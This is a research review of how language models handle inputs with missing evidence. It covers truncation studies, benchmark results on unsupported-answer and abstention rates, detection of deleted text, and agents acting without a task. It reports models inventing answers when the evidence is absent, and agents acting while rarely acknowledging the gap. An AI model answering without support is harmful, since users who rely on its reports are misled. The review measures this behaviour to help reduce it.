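The evidence-keeping cut estimates the first term on the right, the effect of shortening the text. If *E* is the effect of the lost evidence, then for Opus −0.433 = 0.008 + *E*, so *E* is −0.441. For GPT-5.5 it is −0.613 − 0.017 = −0.630. The correction is small for these two models but matters for the smaller ones. Haiku's measured drop is 0.138, but losing the evidence lowered its accuracy by 0.221, and the benefit of a shorter text offset more than a third of that loss.

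This calculation assumes that shortening the text helps just as much when the evidence is missing. That can't be quite right, because a shorter text doesn't make a missing fact easier to find. It is safer to read the last column as the gap between a cut that keeps the evidence and one made without regard to where the evidence is.

The estimate of the first term may also be too low. A quarter of the BABILong samples contain only facts, with no book text for the evidence-keeping cut to remove, so they stay at full length whatever the nominal retention. If their scores didn't change, the average gain on the other samples was about 0.11 for Haiku and 0.14 for Sonnet, a third more than the table shows.

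The distractors in this benchmark are also unusually easy to ignore, because a paragraph from an old book looks nothing like "Mary moved to the hallway". That may be why removing them barely helped Opus and GPT-5.5, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when Lee and colleagues added lookalike text. Removing contract clauses that closely resemble the relevant one might help a strong model more than removing the distractors did here.

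The results on GraphWalks are similar. Removing the middle of the input lowered the four models' scores by 0.352 to 0.427, and all four drops were statistically significant. No model's score changed significantly when the cut kept the evidence. The scores are noisier here, though. On the same full inputs, Haiku scored 0.582 in one set of results and 0.538 in the other.

On MRCR v2, Opus's score fell by 0.565 when the middle was removed and by 0.060 when the evidence was kept. Sonnet's score fell by 0.655 when the middle was removed and by 0.112 when the evidence was kept, and the smaller drop was still significant. Arjmandi suggests that Sonnet relied on parts of the conversation other than the requests and replies kept as evidence. If so, even a careful definition of the evidence can leave out something the model uses.

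For Oolong, Arjmandi scored each answer against the items still in the list and found no significant change in accuracy, but a user would want the answer for the full list. When the middle was cut and 25% was kept, the shortened list had the same correct answer as the full one in 73% of samples, so a question about the most common item can still be answered correctly after a cut that would make a question about one clause unanswerable.

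### Why does Opus still get 28% right?

When the middle of each input was removed to leave 25% of it, only 2 of the 240 BABILong samples (0.8%) kept all their facts, but Opus answered 68 correctly. The gap was wider when 75% was left, with 19 samples keeping all their facts and 135 answered correctly.

Part of the explanation is that few questions need all the facts supplied with them. According to Kuratov and colleagues, a single-fact question in BABILong comes with 2 to 10 facts, only one of which matters, and a three-fact question comes with 4 to 320. One of their examples lists eight movements by Sandra, Mary and Daniel, followed by a question about where Mary is. The last fact, that Mary moved to the hallway, gives the answer. A cut that kept only the first and last of the eight facts would count as a failure to preserve the facts, even though the answer would still be in the input.

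A model can also get some answers right by guessing. The answer to all three types of question is one of six rooms, and each room is correct for roughly 13% to 22% of questions. A model that picked a room at random would get about 40 of the 240 right. Some questions narrow the choice further. For example, the answer to "Where was the football before the bathroom?" is presumably not the bathroom.

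To combine the two explanations, suppose that the deciding facts survive in a share *s* of samples, that Opus answers all of these correctly, and that it guesses among six rooms in the rest. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/6 = 0.283, which gives *s* = 0.14, or about 34 samples. If Opus instead abstained whenever the facts were missing, *s* would be 0.283. The published scores are compatible with any value of *s* from 0.14 to 0.283.

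Haiku's score, by contrast, is oddly low. It got 14 of 240 right after the cut, well below the 40 expected from random guessing, so it can't have been naming a room at random each time. Perhaps it often said that the text didn't contain the answer. It may also have answered in a format that the scoring rejected, since BABILong counts an answer as right only if its first line matches the expected text. Haiku's score on the full inputs was 0.196, barely above chance, which makes the format explanation more plausible. If its answer format changed with text length, some of its apparent gain from shorter texts may be unrelated to distractors.

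Strict text matching is known to mark some correct answers wrong. Gao and colleagues checked 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, a standard benchmark, and found 36 that were marked wrong despite being correct in substance, such as "three" when the expected answer was "3".

More importantly for silent removal, scoring answers by whether they match the right one gives no credit for abstaining. "The text doesn't say where Mary is" and an incorrect "Mary is in the kitchen" both score zero. GPT-5.5 failed on 166 of the 240 samples after the cut. The study measures well how much accuracy is lost, but its scores can't show how many of these failures were abstentions and how many were invented answers.

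### A test with four conditions

To separate these outcomes, a test needs more conditions and a third category of reply. Suppose a company tests a model with 200 questions about its documents, and each question depends on one known passage. It asks every question four times: with the full document, with that passage removed, with an irrelevant passage of the same length removed instead, and with no document. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The numbers below are invented.

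| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 164 | 20 | 16 |
| Irrelevant text removed | 168 | 18 | 14 |
| Evidence removed | 46 | 74 | 80 |
| No document | 36 | 44 | 120 |

Accuracy falls from 82% with the full document to 23% without the evidence, a drop of 59 points. The fair comparison is with the second row, where the document is just as short and just as damaged but still contains the evidence. Accuracy there is 84%, so losing the evidence lowered accuracy by 61 points, and shortening the text may have raised it by 2. Those 2 points are only four questions in this example. Even if no answer changed in the other direction, a difference of that size would arise by chance one time in eight.

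The **unsupported-answer rate** is the share of questions that a model answers without support in the text. With the evidence removed, the model gave 46 right and 74 wrong answers to the 200 questions, all without support, so its rate is 60%. A more cautious model might give the same 46 right answers but only 10 wrong ones, and abstain on the other 144 questions. Its unsupported-answer rate would be 28%, but a test that reports only accuracy would rate the two models as equal, at 23%.

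Measuring the share of unsupported answers that memory explains requires comparing the model's replies with the cut document to its replies with no document, question by question. Suppose that 54 of the 120 unsupported answers match the answer the model gave with no document, and that 30 of those are right and 24 wrong. Memory, in the broad sense that includes defaults such as a 30-day notice period, then accounts for 45% of the unsupported answers. It accounts for 65% of the right ones (30 of 46) and 32% of the wrong ones (24 of 74). The other 66 answers appeared only when the model was given the cut document, and may have come from clues in the remaining text or from luck.

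This share could be too low, because a model can detect that it has no document. Asked about a contract it never received, it may well reply "Which contract?", but answer "30 days" when given 30 of the 60 pages. The company could get a better estimate by telling the model to give its best guess in the no-document condition only. The share could also be too high if there are few possible answers, as with the six rooms, because two guesses will then often match by chance.

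**Needless abstention.** The model abstained on 16 of the 200 questions (8%) when it had the full document, and on 14 (7%) when only irrelevant text was missing. If the second rate had been 30%, the model would have been reacting to any deletion, even one that didn't affect the answer, and its 80 abstentions without the evidence would be much less impressive. Removing only irrelevant text is an especially useful control for a model trained to abstain after deletions, because the model may have learned to detect the deletion rather than the missing evidence.

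Someone has to read the remaining text, or at least search it, to confirm that the evidence is gone. If another clause repeats the notice period, deleting page 41 doesn't remove the evidence, and the test will count a supported answer as unsupported. The irrelevant passage should come from a similar part of the document, and deleting it should leave a similar break in the text, so that both cuts are equally noticeable.

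A language model can grade the answers if people check a sample of its decisions. Gao and colleagues' model wrongly rejected 17 of the 400 answers they checked, which is much better than text matching. However, they used it only to judge whether answers were correct, not to identify abstentions. Two hundred questions are enough to show large effects, but an unsupported-answer rate of 60% still has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

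## How often do models answer anyway when the evidence is missing?

In these tests, models answered between about 1% and about 85% of questions without the evidence. Much of this spread arises because researchers removed the evidence in different ways, chose different models and gave different instructions about when to refuse. Most used searches that missed the right page, deleted the key sentence or asked about things the documents never mentioned, and few cut text at a length limit. But all these tests are relevant to silent removal, because the model's input doesn't show how the text was selected.

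### Deciding whether the evidence is there

Researchers can count unsupported answers only if they know which inputs lack the evidence. Joren and colleagues call an input sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, which takes judgement to apply. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Deleting only the sentence about the train would therefore remove evidence, even though that sentence doesn't mention France.

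The researchers labelled 115 pairs of question and text by hand, then looked for software that could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs without being given the right answer. Searching the text for the right answer's words matched them on only 81%. A search used to confirm that deleting a passage has removed the answer will therefore probably make some mistakes.

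The text was insufficient in 52 of the 115 pairs. The table shows how five models replied to those 52 questions, in percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

When the text was insufficient, the models still answered between 27% and 50% of the questions, counting both right and wrong answers. With only 52 questions, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Error rates differ more clearly between sufficient and insufficient text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3% of questions wrongly when the text was sufficient, the lowest rate of the five models, but 37% when it was insufficient.

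Rates can be higher on standard question sets, which Joren and colleagues sorted with their automatic rater. In one of these sets, Musique, each question combines two to four facts. The rater judged the text insufficient for 277 of 500 Musique questions, and GPT-4o answered about 170 of those correctly. These correct answers alone put its unsupported-answer rate at 61%, and any wrong answers would raise it. Some of the correct answers were probably supported, because the rater makes mistakes. But if it also mislabels 7% of Musique questions, that is about 35 of the 500, far too few to explain 170 correct answers.

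### Some text can be worse than none

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post on this research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no text and 66.1% wrongly when it had insufficient text.

The two percentages don't cover the same questions. The first is for a whole question set, while the second is only for the questions with insufficient text, which may be harder. Rashtchian and Juan don't say which set they used, but of the three in the research, the numbers fit only Musique:

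- On HotpotQA, Gemma answered 37.9% of the questions with insufficient text correctly, so it can't have answered 66.1% wrongly.
- FreshQA had 102 such questions, and no whole number out of 102 comes to 66.1%.
- Musique had 277, and 183 wrong answers out of 277 is 66.1%.

With no text, Gemma gave 51 wrong answers to the 500 Musique questions. Even if all 51 were among the 277 questions that later had insufficient text, its error rate on those would be 18%. A fair comparison is therefore between at most 18% with no text and 66% with insufficient text, which is a smaller increase than the published one but still very large.

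Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra text makes the model more confident. This may be because a model with no text has an obvious reason to abstain, while a model given insufficient text from Musique may have two of the three facts it needs, along with plenty of names and dates of the right kind. The 30 surviving pages of the supply contract could have a similar effect if they include a notice period for price changes, because the model then has a figure to give.

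Other models also abstained less when given text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. These figures are weaker evidence of harm because they include questions whose text contained the answer, which the models were right to answer.

Insufficient text also can't do much to raise the error rate of a model that already guesses without any text. Mistral 3 7B, a small open model, answered 63.6% of the Musique questions wrongly with no text. When Joren and colleagues gave it the accompanying text, sufficient or not, its error rate fell to 59.4%.

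### Editing the evidence out

A passage that still reads smoothly without its evidence resembles a truncated contract more than search results do. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit passages from ten existing question sets sentence by sentence, removing whatever supported the answer and sometimes adding a sentence to keep the text coherent. Human annotators checked the results and agreed with one another more than 98% of the time. In one example, the question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or took public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those shares only for 2015.

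Ming and colleagues gave 18 models available by September 2024 about 2,400 questions, each with a passage that didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the models to use only the passage and to reply "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, replying "unknown" to 62% of the questions, followed by GPT-4o with 60%. The rate was 13% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini.

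Some of the low scores are partly due to how the models worded their replies. In a more lenient count, the researchers also accepted replies containing "no answer", "no information", "unclear" or just "not". This barely changed the results for the best models but raised Phi-3-medium's score from 7% to 25%. On the lenient count, the unsupported-answer rate ranges from 37% to 87%, with a median of about 60%. These figures may still understate the rate for some models, because an invented answer containing the word "not" also counts as an abstention.

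How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 83% of the biomedical questions but only 23% of those from SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results. The benchmark is still in use. For instance, *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual training, uses the task as a stand-in for legal work with incomplete case files.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked each question twice, once with the evidence in the passage and once without, so that they could also measure needless abstention. They built 3,344 such pairs by replacing, deleting or blurring the key information. They told the models to rely only on the passage and to say "I don't know" if it was not enough, then used another model to classify the replies.

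The 39 results are all for open models. Twelve of them come from retesting a model with its reasoning mode switched on, so that it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The unsupported-answer rates range from 12% to 85%, with a median of 35%. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| Model | Answered without the evidence | Abstained despite the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12 | 48 |
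| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 28 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 57 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 85 | 1 |

Olmo-3-7B had the lowest unsupported-answer rate, but it refused nearly half of the questions whose answer was in the passage, so it would be of little use for reading contracts. Qwen3.5-9B looks much better because it had fairly low rates of both errors.

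Reasoning mode made models more likely to answer anyway in 10 of the 12 comparisons, often by 20 points or more. For Qwen3.6-27B, the newest Qwen model in the study, the rate doubled. Thinking for longer therefore doesn't seem to help these models notice a gap. Ming and colleagues had found the opposite with older models when they asked for a brief answer followed by a step-by-step explanation. The best model then abstained on 71.8% of the questions. But that prompt differs from a built-in reasoning mode, and a longer reply has more chances to include one of the phrases that count as an abstention. The newer result seems the better guide to current models, though all 12 comparisons involve Qwen models.

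### When the answer was never in the documents

Developers often tell a model to say so if the search results don't contain the answer. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) tested this instruction on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, they ranked Wikipedia pages with a standard search method and fed them to the model in batches. The prompt asked the model to examine the pages, quote its evidence and reply "Answer not found in the given context" if there was none. On batches without a relevant page, the model still gave an answer 54.3% of the time.

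That figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers treated a batch as having no answer if it lacked the pages that annotators had marked as relevant, but other Wikipedia pages may contain the same fact. Their results suggest that the model got some answers from unmarked pages or from memory. For TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the top 100 search results included a marked page for 72% of the questions, yet the model answered 84% correctly when given those results, so it must have answered at least 12% of all questions correctly without a marked page. Still, 54.3% is close to the 50% that Joren and colleagues measured for the same model on texts that people had checked by hand.

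Researchers can avoid mislabelled pages by generating the documents themselves. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced a method for this called RIKER. Software fills a database with invented people, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents such as leases. The database also records which clauses each document lacks, so researchers know which questions have no answer. The model can't have learned the details in training because they are invented.

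*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used this method to test 35 open models on 172 billion tokens. Some of the unanswerable questions were about people or companies that appeared nowhere in the documents. Others asked about an optional detail that a particular document lacked, which is very close to asking for the notice period in a contract that is missing page 41. The published rates combine both kinds, so we can't tell whether the second kind is harder.

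With inputs of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 made up an answer to 1.19% of these questions. The median model did so for about 26%, and the worst for 78%. Only 7 of the 35 models stayed below 10%. These are best-case figures, because Roig ran each model at four levels of randomness and used its lowest rate.

Roig's conclusion that the rates rise steeply as the input gets longer holds for only some models. GLM 4.6 went from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, but Qwen3 Next 80B rose only from 7% to 8% and then 10%. Across the eleven models tested at all three lengths, the median rate rose only at the longest, from 23% at 32,000 tokens and 22% at 128,000 to 41% at 200,000.

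Roig found that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens weren't tested at that length. Roig left out models that were not built for inputs that long, so we don't know how GLM 4.5 would have done.

If longer inputs do make models more likely to invent answers, truncating a 200,000-token file to 32,000 tokens may delete the evidence but also make some models more likely to respond that they can't find it.

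### A model that abstained 99% of the time

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested how well a small model, Qwen3-4B, answers questions about the past conversations of 50 fictional users. For each question, a search picked five short excerpts from the user's history, and the prompt told the model to say "no, we have not discussed that" if they were not relevant. When the history didn't contain the fact, the model correctly said so 99% of the time.

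However, the same set-up correctly answered only 35.3% of the questions whose answer was in the history. Bad searches may have caused some of these failures, but a model that always denied having discussed the subject would have scored 100% on the missing facts and close to zero on the others.

The questions also made abstaining easy. One asked whether the person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy. If the history doesn't mention one, "no" is both an abstention and the correct answer. Abstaining is harder when a question asks how many days' notice a contract requires, because it presupposes that there is a notice period.

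### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the studies side by side. "Answered anyway" includes right answers as well as wrong ones.

| Study | How the evidence was missing | Models tested | Answered anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joren and colleagues, hand-labelled questions | Related text that doesn't settle the question | 5 | 27–50% |
| Ming and colleagues | A model edited it out of the passage | 18 | 37–87%, median 60% |
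| Wang and colleagues | Search results without a relevant page | 1 | 54% |
| Roig, 32,000 tokens | The documents never contained it | 35 | 1–78%, median 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers replaced, deleted or blurred it | 39 | 12–85%, median 35% |
| Deng | The chat history never contained it | 1 | 1% |

Differences between models can't explain all of this variation. Three of the studies used versions of Qwen3-4B. Without its reasoning mode, the model answered anyway 1% of the time in Deng's test and 27% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test. Roig's figures for two versions of it are 25% and 57%. A single "hallucination rate" for a model is therefore of little use unless we know what evidence was missing and what was left.

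How often models answer anyway may depend on how closely the remaining text matches the question. Deng attributes the 99% to plainly irrelevant search results, which made the instruction to refuse easy to follow. Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia pages chosen because they shared words with the question, so even irrelevant pages could seem relevant.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. For questions that need several facts, they removed only one. The unsupported-answer rate was higher on these questions than on single-fact questions in 37 of the 39 cases. Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode, for instance, answered 79% of the multi-fact questions and 54% of the single-fact ones.

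This isn't a clean comparison, because the questions also differ and some may have remained answerable. Many come from HotpotQA, and earlier research that Roig cites found that nearly 61% of that set's questions can be answered with single-step reasoning, although they are meant to need more. None of these studies kept the question fixed and varied only how closely the remaining text resembled the missing evidence, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to that resemblance.

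In another part of the study, Deng more directly tested the effect of the one-sentence instruction to refuse, using a model that had learned each user's history through extra training and received no excerpts. Adding the instruction raised the share of missing facts that the model correctly denied from 8.7% to 53.3%. Its score on facts that were in the history fell only from 73.7% to 70.7%.

But models often answer anyway even when the prompt explicitly allows them to refuse, as it did in three of the studies with high rates. Wang and colleagues also added up to eight worked examples, half of which showed the model replying that it had found no answer, but this produced no significant improvement.

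Such instructions can also lower accuracy when nothing is missing. Ming and colleagues told models to report any conflict between passages, then gave them ordinary passages that didn't conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

In each of the larger studies, the rates at which the best and worst models answer anyway differ by at least 50 points, and a model's skill at reading documents doesn't predict its rate. In Roig's test, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts that were in the documents (91% and 90%), but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B to almost 50%. In Ming and colleagues' results, Phi-3-medium answered 76% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80%, but was among the worst at abstaining. A company that picks a model by its accuracy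 on complete documents could easily end up with one that rarely abstains when evidence is missing.

Model size also doesn't reliably predict how often a model answers when the evidence is missing. Ming and colleagues found that larger models abstained more than smaller ones from the same family. In Roig's test, however, Llama 3.1 70B invented answers more often than both the 8B version (40%) and the 405B version (27%).

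Newer models seem to answer anyway a little less often, at least without reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the rate fell from 34% for Qwen3-32B to 30% for Qwen3.5-27B and 28% for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 34% for Gemma-2-27B to 23% for Gemma-4-31B. With reasoning switched on, the three Qwen models showed no improvement, with rates of 56%, 54% and 57%.

The closed models in the table's studies, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the leading closed models of late 2026.

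## Can a model tell that part of its input is missing?

Some of the models that answered without evidence may not have noticed that anything was missing, while others may have noticed and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, we need to separate three abilities. If the supply contract is cut from 60 pages to 30, a model that also has the full contract can compare the two versions and list what is missing. A model that has only the 30 pages can at best suspect a gap from clues in the text. The third ability is telling the user about a gap once the model has noticed it. Most of the research tests comparison, but a model whose input was silently cut has no full version to compare against.

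### Finding deleted lines with the original at hand

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The 4,302 tasks cover three domains:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the shortened copy as a student's recitation.
- Number sequences, such as 117, 121, 125, 129, with some of the numbers removed.
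- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, with some of the changed lines removed.

The inputs averaged about 5,000 tokens counting both versions, an eighth the length of the supply contract. The score, F1, combines the share of the missing lines that a model finds with the share of its listed lines that are missing. A model that copied out the whole document would find every missing line but get a low score.

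Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had the best average at 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on pull requests, where no model got above 40%. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.7 points.

Models find added text much more easily than they notice missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests, three models scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the pull requests. Their scores on deletions were 57 points lower on average. The choice of text may explain some of that difference, since a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even to a reader who doesn't have the original.

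Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *The Text Uncanny Valley* by inserting invented lines in the style of each document, such as made-up clauses in real commercial contracts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku still found nearly all the lines inserted into pull requests, but they were far from perfect at finding deletions.

In AbsenceBench, models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suspect that with more deletions, missing lines are more often next to each other, so a model can recite several in a row. But the scoring would produce part of this pattern by itself. If 10 lines of a 100-line poem are missing, a model that finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5% of the remaining ones would list 8 correct lines and 4 or 5 wrong ones, for an F1 of 71%. If 40 are missing, the same model would list 32 correct lines and 3 wrong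 ones, for an F1 of 85%.

These scores are from 2025, and a later model did far better on two of the three domains. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a format for describing benchmarks, reran the test on Claude 4 Sonnet with two versions of the test code. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences with both. On pull requests it scored 44.7% with one version and 23.4% with the other. It found 99.9% and 92.6% of the missing lines, respectively, but scored low because it listed 13 or 26 lines per task when fewer than 4 were missing.

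In the first full run, the better version scored only 71.3% with all tasks pooled. It reached 96.1% after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, added checks and reran the batches that had gone wrong. Current models therefore seem able to make the comparison under good conditions, but they can't yet be relied on to do it.

Deletions may be harder to detect in scanned documents. Tong and colleagues put stray spaces inside words, as text-recognition software often does, and the three models became worse at finding deletions in contracts. A moderate number of spaces hurt performance more than a space between every two letters.

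### Does attention explain the difference?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a vector called a query, *q*, and compares it with a key, *k*, stored for each token it can look back at. Leaving out a scaling factor, token *j* receives this share of the attention:

exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ)

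Attention weights are normalized over only the tokens present, so they always add up to 1. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but deleting a line removes its keys, and the attention it would have received goes to other text.

To test this idea, the researchers marked each deletion with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The table shows average F1 scores in percent.

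| Model | No placeholder | "Missing line" | Underscores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |

The average gain was 35.7%, but this is relative to each model's starting score. In absolute terms it was about 16 points.

The result fits the attention explanation, but almost any other explanation would also predict that a placeholder helps. With a placeholder, the model no longer has to discover the gap and only has to find the marker and look up what the original has at that point. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 52.1% with the clearer marker, so much of its error must come from something other than failing to notice the gap.

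The deleted line still has keys, because the original document is in the same input. A model could look for each line of the original in the copy, and failing to do so is a failure of method as much as of attention. The study didn't measure where the models' attention went. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on poems and numbers also suggest that the weakness isn't a fixed limit of this kind of model.

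A visible marker for removed text helps, whatever the explanation, and this is relevant to how developers should cut text.

### Omissions in medical notes and answer keys

Summaries and notes reword their source, so a reviewer has to compare facts instead of lines. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes of medical consultations, which AI tools now draft from recordings. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A judge, which is a model that grades another model's output, then scored the notes against the transcript.

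The researchers counted how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the sound one; guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions. The two sets of pairs come partly from different stages of the project, which could have skewed the comparison, but the difference grew slightly when the researchers used only the newer omission pairs.

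When judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, no judge design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the prompt or having judges vote made the judges stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling the two kinds of note apart.

Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones did help. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. When run as a series of separate steps, this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. When run as a single long prompt, it caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective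 errors.

Building the pairs was also harder than expected, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the real notes. When every trace of a fact was supposed to have been removed, a later check found that 44% of the attempts had failed. Tests on contracts need the same check for remaining traces.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed answer keys, which should list every acceptable answer. The models noticed a wrong extra answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30% for extra answers and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% isn't clearly different from zero. A reviewer can check a wrong answer that is on the page, but has to think of a missing answer to notice its absence.

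In that study's main tests, the models did not reason before answering, so the results may understate what newer models can do. In a related task, GPT-5.1 was 26 points worse at writing a list that followed a simple rule than at judging single entries. When it could reason first, the difference fell to under 1 point.

The method that worked for medical notes requires the transcript. A model with only the shortened contract can't list what page 41 contained, but it can tell from the user's question to check whether the text states a notice period. This may be why models sometimes abstain after a cut, even though they are poor at noticing omissions in general.

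### Suspecting a cut from the shortened text alone

Fu and colleagues warn that a test with both versions side by side may overestimate how well models would do in more natural settings. After a silent cut, the model has only clues like these:

- A dangling reference, such as "subject to clause 22" in a text that has no clause 22.
- Broken formatting, such as a table without its header or a record that stops halfway.
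- A gap in the numbering, such as the jump from clause 9 to clause 31.
- A question that the text doesn't answer, although a complete document of its kind normally would.

How many of these clues remain depends on the type of cut. Dropping the middle of a contract leaves a jump in the numbering and probably some dangling references. A summary usually has neither, because the model that wrote it produced text that looks complete. In the earlier example about the film *UHF*, where only a person's name was missing, the unanswered question may have been the only clue.

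A single clue is rarely enough to show that part of the input is missing. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the contracts a model receives have pages missing. The clause numbers jump in 90% of those contracts, but also in 10% of complete ones. Out of 1,000 contracts, 45 incomplete ones and 95 complete ones have a jump, so a jump raises the probability of missing pages from 5% to only 32%.

Now suppose the model also finds no notice period. Half of the incomplete contracts lack one, but only 5% of the complete ones do, with or without a jump. About 22 incomplete contracts and 5 complete ones show both clues, so the probability that the contract is incomplete is now 83%. A model that combined the clues would have good reason to warn that text may be missing.

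Few studies directly test whether a model can tell that part of its input is missing. The closest is *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), which examines Laya, a small public model that assigns probabilities to a set of options and writes no text. Laya's software cuts the end off long inputs and sets a flag when it does so. But the model's probabilities give almost no sign of the cut, since they are no more evenly spread than for a complete input and hardly any lower.

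Laya's confidence was no better than chance at detecting cut inputs, with an AUROC of 0.50. AUROC here is the probability that Laya is less confident on a randomly chosen cut input than on a randomly chosen complete one. Laya can't express doubt in words, and a chat model might do better if asked whether its text was complete. Still, the result suggests that developers can't count on a low confidence score to alert them to missing text.

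*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gave models linguistics puzzles, in which a solver works out how a language behaves from a few examples, and deleted one example that the intended solution needs. The prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, but they almost never did. They attempted nearly as many puzzles as they had with all the examples, and their scores fell only slightly. The small drop suggests that they could often still reach the answer, from memory or by another route, so not every failure to abstain was a mistake.

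Neither study tested a chat model by asking it whether its document was complete. Abstention rates in question-answering tests don't show whether a model can tell that text is missing. A model that replies "The text gives no notice period" has recognized that the text doesn't answer the question, but it may have concluded that the contract never set a notice period.

A better test would mix complete and shortened documents, including complete ones with odd numbering. It would ask the model whether anything is missing and count false alarms as well as correct detections.

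### Noticing a gap and telling the user

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether it mentioned a gap before it answered. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures how often a model recognises in its reasoning that information is missing, and how often, having done so, it abstains. If a model recognises the gap in 80 questions and abstains on 20 of them, the second rate is 25%.

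*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this rate can be very low when an agent's task is removed. The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three simulated settings: a household, a set of science experiments and an online shop. At each moment, they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's earlier actions. The prompt allowed the model to act or ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times to each situation.

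The table shows how often the models acted without a task, in percent. The last column gives the share of those actions in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear, as a range across the three settings.

| Model | Household | Science | Shop | Gap acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 37 | 95 | 1–3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73 | 42 | 96 | 92–96 |
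| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88 | 92 | 93 | 36–85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 92 | 99 | 44–96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 92 | 92 | 49–93 |

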